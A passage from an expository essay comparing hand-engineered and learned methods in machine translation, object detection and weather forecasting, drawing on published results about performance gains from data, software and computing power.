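With the old settings, the neural system was again useless on small data and slightly behind the phrase-based system on the full set. General improvements to the network's design and training raised its score on the smallest set from 0 to 7.2 points, and adapting it to small data added another 9.4. Over half of that second gain came from cutting the vocabulary from 14,000 word pieces to 2,000, since the network can't learn much about a piece that appears only a few times in the training data. Most of the rest came from hiding random words during training, which stops the network from memorising its few examples. The tuned system beat the phrase-based one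 at every data size. In a separate test on Korean, with 94,000 sentence pairs, it scored 10.4 and the phrase-based system scored 6.6.

This result changes the comparison between the methods but not the phrase-based slope, because Sennrich and Zhang varied only the amount of text they trained the phrase-based system on. The system gained 10.7 points over five doublings of that text and showed no plateau. It gained more per doubling than in the 2017 experiment, but the two gains are hard to compare because the language, test and range of sizes were different.

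The neural curve was extremely steep partly because of bad settings. Better settings raise the score at the low end, which reduces the neural gain per doubling from 5.1 points to 3.2. That is still 1.5 times the phrase-based gain, so the neural lead grew from 0.7 points to 6.2 over the range. The lead would have grown slightly more with better settings for the full set, because the final settings were the best ones for the smallest set, and an earlier version scored 33.6 on the largest.

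A large language model could have changed the result with little training data. In the 2017 experiment, one added 5.4 points to the phrase-based system's score with the smallest training set, while the tuned neural system's lead at 100,000 words was less than one point. Sennrich and Zhang reply that neural systems can also use plain text, for example by translating it back into the source language to create artificial sentence pairs, so this advantage was no longer unique to phrase-based systems. Moses was also not the strongest engineered system for the job. Koehn and Knowles acknowledge that statistical systems that model how phrases nest inside each other, or that use grammar, had beaten ordinary phrase-based ones on German and English.

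Better design and tuning raised the neural system's score by about seven points on the same 3.2 million words. No one made a similar effort for the phrase-based system in this experiment, though its developers had been refining it for over a decade.

### Rule-based translation

Before statistical systems became dominant, many translation programs used rules and dictionaries written by linguists. For the Spanish sentence above, such a program would look up *casa* and *roja*, identify them as a noun and an adjective, and apply a rule that puts the English adjective first.

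A faster computer does little to improve the translations of a program like this. A machine a thousand times faster applies the same rules and produces the same sentence sooner. If a sentence has several possible structures, extra speed lets the program examine more of them, but it still chooses between them using preferences that someone wrote by hand. Another billion words of text don't help either unless a linguist studies them and writes new rules. Improvement comes almost entirely from human labour, and each new rule can interfere with existing ones.

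Sutton's description of built-in knowledge fits this kind of system well but fits phrase-based translation much less well, although both have now disappeared from most products. Turchi and colleagues proposed putting linguistic rules back in to fill the phrase table faster than new text could. They mentioned only briefly that a radically different way of representing language might remove the limits they had found.

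### The systems that took over

Neural networks provided a different representation of words. A phrase table treats *casa roja* and *casa verde* as unrelated entries, while a network represents similar words by similar lists of numbers, so what it learns about one helps it translate the other. The network also uses the whole source sentence and everything it has translated so far, while an n-gram model uses only the previous few words.

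Neural systems replaced phrase-based ones quickly. Koehn and Knowles list Google, the World Intellectual Property Organization and Systran, a company known for rule-based translation, among those that had adopted neural systems by 2016. Phrase-based entries soon became rare in the field's annual competitions. Google Research's *Recent Advances in Google Translate* describes later improvements, including networks that learn many languages together and better use of plain text. These improvements raised the service's BLEU scores by an average of 5 points across more than 100 languages.

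As of 2026, the main translation services run on neural networks. General-purpose language models also translate, without a phrase table or a separate model of the output language. N-gram counts have found new uses outside translation, on collections of trillions of words.

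## Object detection with deformable part models

An object detector has to find every object of a given kind in a photograph and draw a box around each one. The deformable part model, which compares templates with hand-designed image features, was a leading method until neural networks displaced it in 2013 and 2014. It's a good test of Sutton's argument because his essay criticises features of this kind, and the researchers who surpassed the model said that progress had plateaued.

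### Features, templates and movable parts

Pixel values change with the lighting, so the part model uses histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs introduced in 2005 for finding people. The program calculates how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel and in which direction. It divides the image into small square cells, typically eight pixels wide, and adds up the changes in each direction within each cell. A cell on the edge of a door, for example, has a large total in one direction. The program scales each cell's totals by those of neighbouring cells, so that bright and dim photographs of the same scene give similar numbers. The totals keep outlines but discard most of the colour and fine texture.

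A template is a grid of weights, one for each direction in each cell. The program multiplies each weight by the matching total in one window of the image and adds up the results, then repeats this for windows at every position and size. A typical image has about 250,000 windows.

A rigid template for a bicycle fits badly when the rider turns the front wheel. The part model therefore combines a coarse root template for the whole object with several finer templates for its parts, and lets each part move at a cost:

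score(p₀) = F₀ · φ(p₀) + Σᵢ max over pᵢ of [Fᵢ · φ(pᵢ) − dᵢ(pᵢ − p₀ − vᵢ)] + b

Here φ(p) stands for the features at position p, F₀ is the root template and Fᵢ is the template for part i. vᵢ is the usual position of part i relative to the root, and the penalty dᵢ grows roughly with the square of the part's distance from that position. The constant b makes the scores of different models comparable.

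Suppose the wheel template scores 2 at its usual position and 6 three cells to the right. If the penalty is 0.3 times the squared distance, moving the template subtracts 2.7 from the score and leaves 3.3, which is still higher than 2, so the program moves it. The standard version has six such models of eight parts each for every class, to cover different views. The program uses whichever model scores highest.

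The training photographs have boxes around whole objects but no labels for the parts. Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues (2009) solved this in *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part-Based Models* by alternating between two steps. The program first uses its current templates to find the best position for each part in each training object. It then holds those positions fixed and adjusts the weights so that real objects score higher than background. The program repeats both steps, using the new templates to find better part positions.

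A faster computer finds the same boxes sooner, but more hardware could improve accuracy only if engineers used it to train on more photographs or to run more templates.

### The PASCAL VOC plateau

The main test was PASCAL VOC, an annual competition that ended in 2012 and had 20 classes of object. A detection counts as correct if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes is more than half of the area they cover together. The program ranks its detections by confidence. Suppose a test set contains two buses and the three most confident detections are right, wrong and right. Precision, the share of detections so far that are correct, is 100% when the program finds the first bus and about 67% when it finds the second, so the average precision is about 83%. Mean average precision is the average of this figure over all classes.

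The best reported scores rose markedly from 2006 onwards, but the yearly results aren't directly comparable. Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, explain that the organisers released entirely new images each year up to 2008, added to the existing ones from 2009 and changed the formula for average precision in 2010. Results on the same test images are a better guide:

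| System | 2007 test | 2010 test | 2012 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part model, basic 2009 version | 26% | – | – |
| Part model, release 5 | 33.7% | 33.4% | – |
| Part model with rescoring, Oxford's 2012 entry | – | – | 39.1% |
| University of Amsterdam, 2012 winner | – | – | 40.9% |
| SegDPM (2013), part model with segmentation | – | 40.4% | – |
| R-CNN | 58.5% | 53.7% | 53.3% |

*Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) introduced R-CNN, which picks out about 2,000 regions of an image that might contain an object, runs each one through a neural network and classifies the result. According to the paper's abstract, performance on PASCAL VOC "has plateaued in the last few years". The introduction is milder, describing slow progress from 2010 to 2012, with small gains from combining systems and from minor variations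 on successful methods.

The table is consistent with a plateau at about 41% in 2012 and 2013, but the part model itself had improved. On the 2007 test, its score rose nearly eight points between the basic version and release 5, though some of this gain may come from refinements not included in the basic score, such as adjusting the final boxes. Adding other engineered components, as in SegDPM, brought further gains.

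The competition is weak evidence about returns to hardware, because it gave entrants little additional data from year to year. The number of training images grew until 2011 and then stayed the same for detection in 2012. For the 11 classes with published counts in both years, images per class rose by about 17% between 2010 and 2012, or less than a quarter of a doubling. The 2012 competition had a separate category for detectors trained on outside data, but nobody entered it.

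Hand-designed features could also still be improved on another task in the same competition, which was to identify the classes in each image without locating the objects. The 2012 winner used a conventional pipeline of engineered features and beat the best 2011 results on 19 of the 20 classes, although the training set had not grown.

### Ten times the data

Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues (2015), in *Do We Need More Training Data?*, tested directly whether more photographs would help. They took the 11 VOC classes with the fewest examples, downloaded photographs from Flickr using the organisers' method and paid people online to draw the boxes. This increased the number of labelled objects from 6,167 to 81,075. To check quality, they asked someone to compare pairs of horse boxes from the old and new sets, and that person preferred the new one 51% of the time.

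At first, more data sometimes made a detector worse. Training balances fitting the examples against keeping the weights small, and standard software used the same setting for that balance with any amount of data. With many more examples, fitting dominated and the detector overfitted. Scores rose again when the researchers chose the setting separately for each training set.

Zhu and colleagues trained mixtures of up to 16 rigid templates on all 11 classes. In more detailed tests on faces and buses, the gains became very small after about 100 examples per template and about ten templates. All 11 curves rise in roughly straight lines on a logarithmic axis, much like the translation curve of Turchi and colleagues, though they appear to flatten on a linear axis. The slope is very low. Even for motorbikes, which had the steepest curve, Zhu and colleagues estimated that 95% average precision would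 take a trillion examples.

The gain per doubling of examples is easier to calculate for faces. Rigid templates reached 76% with 900 examples, and Zhu and colleagues estimated that the templates would need ten billion to reach 91%. That is a gain of 15 points over 23 doublings, or about 0.6 points per doubling.

Cleaner data helped a little. A single template for all faces did worse than one trained only on the frontal faces in the same set, because the other views blurred the template. Grouping the training objects by hand instead of automatically added 2% to 5%. But labelling every horse twice and keeping only the boxes that agreed made no significant difference.

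Changing the model's structure helped more. Zhu and colleagues tested part models only on faces and buses:

| Model | Faces | Buses |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid templates | 76% | 56% |
| Part model that finds its own parts | 79% | 63% |
| Part model with parts labelled by people | 91% | – |

The last model used fewer than 200 faces. It scored 15 points higher than the rigid templates, which used the same HOG features, so the features were not what limited the templates. A part model can recognise arrangements of parts that never appear together in the training data, while a rigid template needs training examples of each arrangement. But the extra labels also gave this model information that the others lacked.

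Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues, who designed the part model, wrote in *Visual Object Detection with Deformable Part Models* (2013) that their kind of training benefits from large datasets. But Zhu and colleagues reported that the performance of part models, too, levelled off with the data then available, even when they combined several models. They also built a version that could store 2,000 arrangements of parts and run almost as fast as a standard model with six components. It didn't significantly improve detection, so the computation needed to store more arrangements was not the main obstacle.

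### A hundred thousand detectors on one machine

Google researchers used more efficient detection to recognise more kinds of object. In *Fast, Accurate Detection of 100,000 Object Classes on a Single Machine*, Dean, Ruzon and colleagues (2013) ran part models for 100,000 classes, 5,000 times as many as in PASCAL VOC. Together these models contained over a million part templates, far too many to compare with every window of an image.

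The program instead recorded which of a fixed, randomly chosen set of feature values was largest in each window. It repeated this with other sets, up to thousands of times, and used groups of the results to look up templates with the same results. Templates that came up often were likely to match, so the program calculated exact scores only for those. The lookup takes about the same time however many templates there are.

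Dean and colleagues measured accuracy at three speeds:

| Time per image | Mean average precision | Speed-up over exact calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 7% | 62,500 |
| 28 seconds | 11% | 17,857 |
| 76 seconds | 16% | 6,580 |

The abstract's figures for the system, a time of less than 20 seconds and a score of about 16%, come from different settings. Multiplying the times by the speed-ups shows that the exact calculation would have taken almost six days per image.

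Each doubling of computing raised this system's accuracy by nearly three points. The extra computing recovered accuracy that the shortcut had lost, so the gains would stop once the program matched the exact calculation. On the 2007 VOC test, the shortcut scored 24% at its best settings, while the basic part model scored 26%. Dean and colleagues attributed much of the difference to leaving out the root template, which their method couldn't handle.

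The low scores on 100,000 classes also reflect poor training data. The team trained the detectors in under a day on 5,000 machines, using 32 million web search images that had no bounding boxes and many wrong labels. A search for "jaguar", for example, could return cars or cats. Better labels might have raised the scores without any change to the model.

Learned features soon made it possible to handle many classes with less computation. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues estimated that R-CNN could run 10,000 detectors on an ordinary processor in about a minute per image and still score 59% on the VOC classes. At that number of classes, Dean and colleagues' system scored about 16% and took five minutes. R-CNN calculates its features once and uses them for every class, so each additional class adds very little computation.

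### Learned features in a part model

R-CNN replaced both the features and the part model, so its better results don't show which of the two had limited detection accuracy. *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks* (Girshick, Iandola and colleagues, 2014) separated the two by running a part model on features from a neural network. The paper also showed that a part model can be written as a network. One layer applies the templates, another finds the best position for each part, and later layers combine the scores and choose the best view.

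Their results on the 2007 VOC test were:

| Features | Parts | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| HOG | none | 25.2% |
| HOG | 8 | 33.7% |
| Learned | none | 43.3% |
| Learned | 8 | 44.4% |
| Learned, with small shifts allowed | none | 45.2% |

Adding parts gained 8.5 points with HOG but only 1.1 with learned features, where a simpler method did slightly better than adding parts. It replaced each feature value with the largest value nearby, so that features could shift a little without penalty. Many of the network's features already responded to things like a cat's head or a human face, so separate part templates added less.

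The best part model gained between 11 and 12 points when learned features replaced HOG, but its training also changed. The new system was trained to treat boxes that only partly covered an object as mistakes. Without these examples its score fell to 38.8%, only five points above the HOG version. The researchers did not report whether the same examples would have helped HOG, so the features accounted for between five and 12 points of the gain.

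On the 2012 test, this part model scored 41.6%, barely more than the 40.9% that year's winner reached by combining hand-designed features with other components. R-CNN's large lead appeared when Girshick, Donahue and colleagues continued training the network on VOC images, which is called fine-tuning. On the 2007 test, fine-tuning raised its score from 46.2% to 54.2%, and adjusting the final boxes, an idea taken from the part model, raised it to 58.5%.

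HOG therefore explains some of the stall, but being able to adapt the features to the task also mattered. The part model also lost one of its main developers to neural networks when Ross Girshick, who had co-authored it and worked on Oxford's 2012 entry, went on to lead the work on R-CNN.

### Unequal training data

Before fine-tuning, R-CNN's network had trained on 1.2 million labelled ImageNet images, about a hundred times as many as the 11,540 in the 2012 VOC training set. The part model with learned features used the same pretrained network. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues considered pretraining necessary because VOC had too little data to train a large network. The ImageNet labels identified what was in each image but not where it was, so a part model could not have used them as directly.

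A neural network alone didn't guarantee a high score either. DetectorNet, another neural detector from 2013, scored 30.5% on the 2007 test, three percentage points below the deformable part model.

An experiment on ImageNet's 200-class detection test shows how R-CNN used extra data. With the pretrained network fixed and only simple classifiers trained on its features, adding up to 500 examples per class raised the score from 20.9% to 24.1%, but adding up to 1,000 raised it no further. Fine-tuning the network on the small original set gave 26.5%, and including the extra examples gave 29.7%. Simple classifiers stopped improving even on learned features, while a system that could change its features still gained from the same data.

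R-CNN also improved with a larger network. In an updated version of the paper, a 16-layer network raised its score on the 2007 VOC test from 58.5% to 66.0%. The larger network needed about seven times as much computing per image, so the score rose 2.7 points per doubling of computing, although the better design probably contributed too. By 2015, Guo and Gould had combined several networks and added training images from Microsoft's COCO collection to reach the top VOC 2012 detection score.

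## Weather forecasting by physical simulation

Deformable part models lost one of their main developers soon after neural features overtook them, so their scores can't show what further work would have achieved. Physical weather models have a more complete record. Governments kept funding them and large teams kept improving them, both before and after competing learned models arrived in 2022. If hand-built knowledge had reached a limit in this field, about forty years of daily forecasts should show it.

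### Equations on a grid

Numerical weather prediction starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere and calculates how it will change. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) lists the physical laws used: the equations of motion for air on a rotating planet, conservation of mass and energy, and the gas law that links pressure, density and temperature. Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed forecasting this way at the start of the twentieth century, but nobody could solve the full set of equations until supercomputers became available in the 1970s.

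Even then the solutions were approximate. A weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and moves time forward in short steps. Suppose a cell 16 km wide has a temperature of 10°C, the cell to its west is at 12°C, and the wind blows from the west at 8 metres a second. In ten minutes the air moves 4.8 km, or 30% of the cell's width. A simple scheme therefore raises the temperature by 30% of the difference:

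new temperature = 10 + 0.3 · (12 − 10) = 10.6°C

The full model makes similar calculations for wind, pressure and humidity in every cell.

In a weather model with a coarse grid, a thunderstorm a few kilometres wide fits inside one cell, so the model can't simulate it. Instead, a separate formula uses the cell's average temperature and humidity to estimate how much heat and moisture storms carry upwards. Models also use this method, called parameterisation, for sunlight, cloud droplets and turbulence near the ground. With a finer grid, the model starts to simulate the larger storms itself, but the usual storm formulas are designed for models that simulate none of them. Scientists may therefore have to rewrite a formula before a finer grid brings its full benefit.

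The model also needs a good starting state. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites supply about ten million usable observations a day, with large gaps between them. Data assimilation fills the gaps by combining the observations with the latest short-range forecast. For a single temperature, this is a weighted average:

analysis = forecast + w · (observation − forecast), where w = σf² / (σf² + σo²)

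Here σf and σo are the typical errors of the forecast and the observation. If the forecast is 10°C with a typical error of 1°C, and a thermometer reads 12°C with a typical error of 2°C, then w is 1/5 and the analysis is 10.4°C. A better model has a smaller σf, so it also improves the starting state of the next forecast.

In 1997 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) introduced a more powerful method, 4D-Var. It searches for the starting state that brings the model closest to all the observations over several hours. In 2015 this took about 100 repeated calculations over a 12-hour period.

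Errors in one place can spoil a forecast thousands of kilometres away. In February 2014, a six-day forecast for Europe went badly wrong. ECMWF's scientists reran it while holding the model close to the analysed weather over the tropical East Pacific, where there were few wind observations, and the error over Europe fell by about half.

Because small errors grow, forecasters also run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states. If 20 of 50 forecasts produce rain in London, the estimated chance of rain is 40%. In 2015 ECMWF ran a 50-member ensemble alongside HRES, a single forecast on a finer grid.

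### What a finer grid costs

Halving the grid spacing in all three dimensions divides each cell into 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 smaller ones. The time step usually has to shrink as well. If the air in the temperature example moved 1.5 cell widths in one step instead of 0.3, the simple scheme would give 10 + 1.5 · 2 = 13°C, which is warmer than either cell, and the error would grow with every further step. Cells half as wide therefore need steps half as long, so the simulation takes 8 × 2 = 16 times as much computing. Halving only the horizontal spacing gives 4 times as many cells and twice as many steps, which takes 4 × 2 = 8 times as much computing.

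ECMWF began in 1979 with 15 vertical levels and a horizontal spacing of 1.875 degrees, which is about 210 km at the equator. Applying the horizontal rule to its later grids gives the following costs:

| Date | Horizontal spacing | Computing needed, relative to 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 210 km | 1 |
| February 2006 | 25 km | 590 |
| January 2010 | 16 km | 2,300 |
| March 2016 | 9 km | 12,700 |

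*Increased resolution in the ECMWF deterministic and ensemble prediction systems* (Miller et al., 2010) gives the spacings for 2006 and 2010. The model also gained many vertical levels. The 1979 grid had about 280,000 points, while the 2016 grid had more than 900 million, according to ECMWF. If the time step had shrunk in proportion to the spacing, the 2016 grid would have needed about 75,000 times as much computing as the 1979 grid.

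Better software reduced the computing needed for a forecast. With a 16 km grid and winds of 100 metres a second, a simple scheme would need steps of 160 seconds or less, because it becomes unstable if air crosses more than one cell per step. ECMWF used ten-minute steps because it had adopted numerical methods that remain stable when air crosses several cells at once. It therefore needed only about a quarter as many steps, and could use the computing it saved for a finer grid.

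Refining the horizontal grid from 9 km to 1 km would multiply the computation by 9 × 9 × 9 = 729. Bauer and colleagues estimated that the next generation of models would be 100 to 1,000 times larger than those of 2015 and need about ten times as much electricity. They were also unsure whether grids of about 1 km would remove all the uncertainty about storms.

### A day per decade

The usual test of a forecast uses the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly half its value at sea level. A map of this height shows the large-scale flow of the atmosphere. Forecasters subtract the average for the time of year from both the forecast and the actual map, then calculate the correlation between the two results. A correlation above 60% indicates a useful forecast, and one above 80% indicates a very accurate one.

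Forecasts three to ten days ahead improved by about one day per decade for more than thirty years. In 2015, a six-day forecast was as accurate as a five-day forecast had been in 2005. *Some aspects of the improvement in skill of numerical weather prediction* (Simmons and Hollingsworth, 2001) found a similar gain in the northern hemisphere between 1990 and 2001. In the southern hemisphere, forecasts improved by a day in three years.

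For forecasts to stay useful for more days at a steady rate of improvement, their errors must keep shrinking by the same proportion. In Simmons and Hollingsworth's data, the error roughly doubles between the first and second day of a forecast, so halving it makes a short-range forecast useful for about one more day. Between 1997 and 2001, ECMWF's one-day error in the northern hemisphere fell by about a third, from 13.4 to 9.1 metres, which is equivalent to a gain of about half a day.

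Computing power grew much faster, by about tenfold every five years since the 1980s according to Bauer and colleagues, or 6.6 doublings per decade. Even if computing accounted for all the improvement in forecasts, each doubling would have added less than four hours of forecast range. The gain per doubling was small by this measure, but the gains continued for decades.

Improvements in forecasting can't continue forever, because the atmosphere amplifies small disturbances. Bauer and colleagues put the limit of prediction at about one to two weeks ahead for high-impact weather and about a month for large-scale patterns. These limits apply to any forecasting method, including a learned one.

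### A pause that looked like a plateau

From the end of 2009, ECMWF's six-day score for the northern hemisphere stayed flat for more than three years, although new versions of the model had done better in tests. Thorpe et al. (2013), in *An evaluation of recent performance of ECMWF's forecasts*, investigated whether the forecasts had reached a plateau. They used an approximate relation between the score and the typical error E:

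score ≈ 1 − E² / (2A²)

A measures how far the atmosphere departs from its usual state. If the error is 53 metres and A is 94 metres, the score is 84%. If A rises to 100 metres and the error stays the same, the score rises to 86%, although the forecasts are no more accurate.

Something like this happened in the winters of 2009–10 and 2010–11, when air pressure stayed unusually high over the Arctic. Scores rose well above their trend, so later improvements only kept them at that level. But the typical error continued to fall for most of the period.

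Thorpe and his co-authors worked at ECMWF and had an interest in showing that progress had continued, but they could check the result against ERA-Interim, a system that ECMWF had frozen at its 2006 version and run on a coarser 80 km grid. ERA-Interim's scores also jumped and then fell back, although nobody had changed its software. The gap between its scores and those of the operational forecasts continued to widen.

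### Separating the causes

ERA-Interim also shows how much forecasts gained from better observations. From 2001 to early 2013, its score rose by about 1.5 percentage points per decade, which Thorpe et al. thought was most likely due to the improving observation network. The operational score rose by about 7.5 points per decade, so observations alone account for about a fifth of the gain. This probably understates their value, because frozen software can't fully use new instruments. Some gains can come from improving software and observations together, just as some come from combining new programs with new computers.

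Källén and Magnusson (2013), in *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system*, used ERA-Interim and a mathematical model of error growth to study thirty years of progress. They found that improvements to the forecast model contributed most. Better starting states also contributed substantially around 2000, while new observations mattered less. However, all the ERA-Interim forecasts come from the satellite era, and the study covers only the middle of the lower atmosphere outside the tropics. The gains attributed to the forecast model also include both finer grids and better physics.

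The opposite test is to rerun old forecasts with newer software. Simmons and Hollingsworth report one-day errors for two such reruns of 1989, made while ECMWF was reanalysing past weather:

| Forecasts | Northern hemisphere | Southern hemisphere |
|---|---|---|
| 1989, original | 14.7 m | 22.0 m |
| 1989, rerun with the 1995 system on a coarser grid | 14.4 m | 22.0 m |
| 1989, rerun with many later improvements | 12.8 m | 16.5 m |
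| 2000–01, original | 9.1 m | 10.7 m |

The second rerun achieved about a third of the total improvement in the north and half of it in the south. Software accounts for only part of this, because the rerun also used a better collection of old observations than forecasters had in 1989. The rest of the total improvement came from newer observations, 4D-Var and a finer grid, and perhaps from differences in the weather between the two periods.

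Much of the southern hemisphere's progress came from satellite data. Southern forecasts were much worse in the early 1980s because the region had fewer ground stations and aircraft. Satellites were already collecting data then, but the rapid gains began with 4D-Var in 1997, followed by new methods for using raw satellite measurements. Better software therefore made the observations more useful, and faster computers made that software practical to run.

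### What is left for computing power

ECMWF tests each new version alongside the old one before adopting it, so some of its trials directly estimate the gain from a finer grid. Simmons and Hollingsworth list the upgrades from 1997 to 2000 that noticeably changed the one-day error. Together, these upgrades reduced the error by 4.7 metres in the north and 9.1 metres in the south. The November 2000 upgrade, which refined the horizontal grids of both the forecast model and 4D-Var, contributed 0.8 metres (17%) of the reduction in the north and 0.7 metres (8%) in the south.

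The 2016 upgrade may have helped more. ECMWF put its gain at up to half a day, or up to five years of normal progress. By the horizontal rule, going from 16 to 9 km takes 5.6 times as much computing, so each doubling would have added up to five hours. But this upgrade included other changes, and ECMWF credits the combination with improving both accuracy and computational efficiency. *Towards a global meso-scale model* (Untch et al., 2006) also credits finer grids with major improvements over the centre's history.

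Finer grids therefore seem to have supplied a noticeable but minor part of the gain in the late 1990s. Computing's full contribution was larger, since faster machines also ran the ensembles, 4D-Var and more detailed physics. None of these studies ran one fixed model at several grid spacings with the same observations, which would be a cleaner test. A regression of forecast error on computing power, such as the one that Neil Thompson, Ge and Manso published in 2022, can't separate the effect of computing from the effects of software and observations, which improved over the same years.

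### Learned weather models

The first learned models to challenge HRES appeared in 2022 and 2023. They included GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and FuXi from a team in Shanghai. GraphCast uses a neural network to predict the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours earlier, then feeds the result back in to predict further ahead. It has no equations of motion or formulas for storms. These models often have a lower average error than HRES and can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor.

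Forecasting centres soon adopted learned models. ECMWF has run a learned system, AIFS, operationally alongside its physical model since 2025. The US weather agency, NOAA, has also put learned models into operation. One produces a 16-day forecast with 0.3% of the computing that its physical counterpart needs, according to Jacobs in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power*. NOAA says the new models may extend useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours, a gain that physical models would take most of a decade to make at their usual pace.

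The small amount of computing a learned model needs to make a forecast doesn't include training or the physical simulation behind the training data. Most learned models train on ERA5, which ECMWF made by running the 2016 version of its physical model and assimilation system over decades of old observations. A learned model usually trains on the years from 1979 to 2017, with a complete map of the atmosphere for every few hours. Observations alone would leave most of each map blank.

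Daryl Kleist of NOAA, quoted by Jacobs, says that much of the learned models' gain in skill comes from training on analysis data, most of it from older physical systems. European weather services also rely on such data. *Anemoi*, which describes their shared software for building learned models, lists ECMWF's analyses, forecasts and ERA5 as data sources, along with direct observations. Similarly, Stockfish's first neural network learned from searches that used the handcrafted evaluation it then replaced.

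Most learned models also need the physical system for every forecast, because they start from its analysis, an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. Comparing the two kinds of forecast therefore mainly tests how well each predicts changes from that starting state. If a centre switched off its physical model, it would need another way to produce the starting state.

### Record-breaking weather

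A model that learns from past weather may fail when the weather is more extreme than anything in its training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested this on record heat, cold and wind in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They found about 160,000 heat records, 33,000 cold records and 53,000 wind records in 2020 alone, counting each place and time separately (Carbon Brief, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*). The physics-based model HRES had smaller errors on these records than the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi at nearly all forecast ranges.

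Zhang explains in AlphaGalileo's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes* that physical laws can in theory represent situations that have never occurred. A press release from KIT (2026), the German university where Zhang now works, suggests adding simulated extreme events to the training data or combining learned and physical models. Either approach would make learned models depend even more on physical simulation.

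*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that the comparison was unfair. The learned models that Zhang and colleagues tested were trained to minimise squared error, and the best way to do that is to predict the average of all likely outcomes. HRES instead simulates one possible outcome.

For example, suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 34°C or 40°C, and the local record is 38°C. A perfect averaging model forecasts 37°C every time, so its average squared error is 9 and it never predicts a record. A single simulation that picks one of the two outcomes at random has an average squared error of 18, but predicts a record half the time. The averaging model does better on squared error and worse on predicting records, even though both models are based on the same odds.

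The Met Office's *New research shows AI can produce trustworthy, physically realistic weather forecasts* describes the same averaging as a cause of blurred fronts and storm centres. The Met Office's own learned model, FastNet, is about as accurate overall as its physical global model. To keep small details sharp, FastNet's developers changed the training to preserve a realistic distribution of energy between large and small weather patterns.

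Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing ensembles. They tested two learned ensembles from Google DeepMind, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against ECMWF's physical ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. They also tested the physical ensemble after correcting its average and spread at each location with a simple statistical formula fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The first two rows below show how much each system improved on the uncorrected ensemble three days ahead. The last row gives the range over forecasts up to five days ahead.

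| | Physical | Physical, corrected | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better score for all temperatures | – | 14% | 17% | 25% |
| Better score for predicting heat records | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Heat records hotter than every ensemble member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

Both learned ensembles beat the physical one on heat records. But the simple correction closed more than half of the physical ensemble's gap with WeatherNext 2 on the first two measures, and all of it on the third. Much of the physical ensemble's weakness therefore came from a consistent local bias and too little spread between its members, which weather services routinely correct before they issue forecasts. However, the correction also made the ensemble predict heat records too often.

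The result also depends on which temperatures are treated as true. These scores use ECMWF's operational analyses, which the two learned ensembles had trained on. ERA5 and the operational analyses each contained more than 600,000 heat records for 2022 but had only about 317,000 in common. When scored against ERA5, the learned ensembles had no consistent lead on records. When scored against 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext 2 beat the uncorrected physical ensemble by 10% at three days ahead and 19% at three and a half, while WeatherGen beat it by 7% and 16%. WeatherNext 2's three-day lead was larger against the analyses, at 24%, and some of that may reflect how well the learned models reproduce the analyses rather than the weather.

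The study by Wessel and colleagues removes the main evidence that physical models predict heat records better than learned models do. But it covers only one variable in one year and doesn't test cold or wind records, and ECMWF has since given its ensemble a finer grid. The study also doesn't rule out that learned models will fail on weather far outside their training data.

### The physical model since 2022

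The physical model's scores were still rising in 2020, before learned models arrived, according to ECMWF's *Forecast performance in 2020*. Work on the physical model continued after that. AlphaGalileo's *Forecast upgrade improves wind and temperature predictions* reports that an upgrade in November 2024 substantially improved forecasts of temperature and wind near the ground, especially in the northern winter.

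In May 2026 ECMWF announced upgrades to both its physical model and AIFS. The physical model gained a better treatment of sudden heavy rain and a new sea-ice model, and AIFS gained its first forecasts of waves and snow cover. Thirty-four countries support the centre, according to Qubit's *Jelentősen javul a középtávú időjárás-előrejelzés néhány új fejlesztésnek köszönhetően* (2026), a Hungarian news report. In chess, by contrast, Stockfish's developers stopped developing the handcrafted evaluation as soon as they had a neural one.

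ECMWF is also trying to make learned forecasts less dependent on the physical model. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes AI-DOP, a system that forecasts directly from observations rather than from a physical analysis. In November 2026, the centre was bringing AI-DOP into real-time use to demonstrate that such forecasts can capture significant weather events. ECMWF's main forecasts still started from a 4D-Var analysis.

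## How software gains compared with hardware gains

Faster computers, better software and new observations all improved weather forecasts at the same time, and progress in most other fields has a similar mix of causes. Three studies of software or hardware gains across many problems produced widely different results, largely because they measured different things.

### Six fields in 2013

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, gathered records from SAT solving, game playing, factoring, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. She concluded that gains from better algorithms had been roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Where she had no direct measurement, she subtracted a rough estimate of hardware's contribution from total progress.

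Chess shows how uncertain that subtraction can be. In 2008 the Swedish rating list moved to computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, and its average program gained 120 points. A new version of the engine Rybka took the lead at the same time, so the list alone can't show how much of the jump in the top rating came from the engine. Grace could tell that the engine mattered because two other lists had large jumps at about the same time without changing their hardware. Those jumps also count against Hippke's view that the jump was a quirk of the Swedish list.

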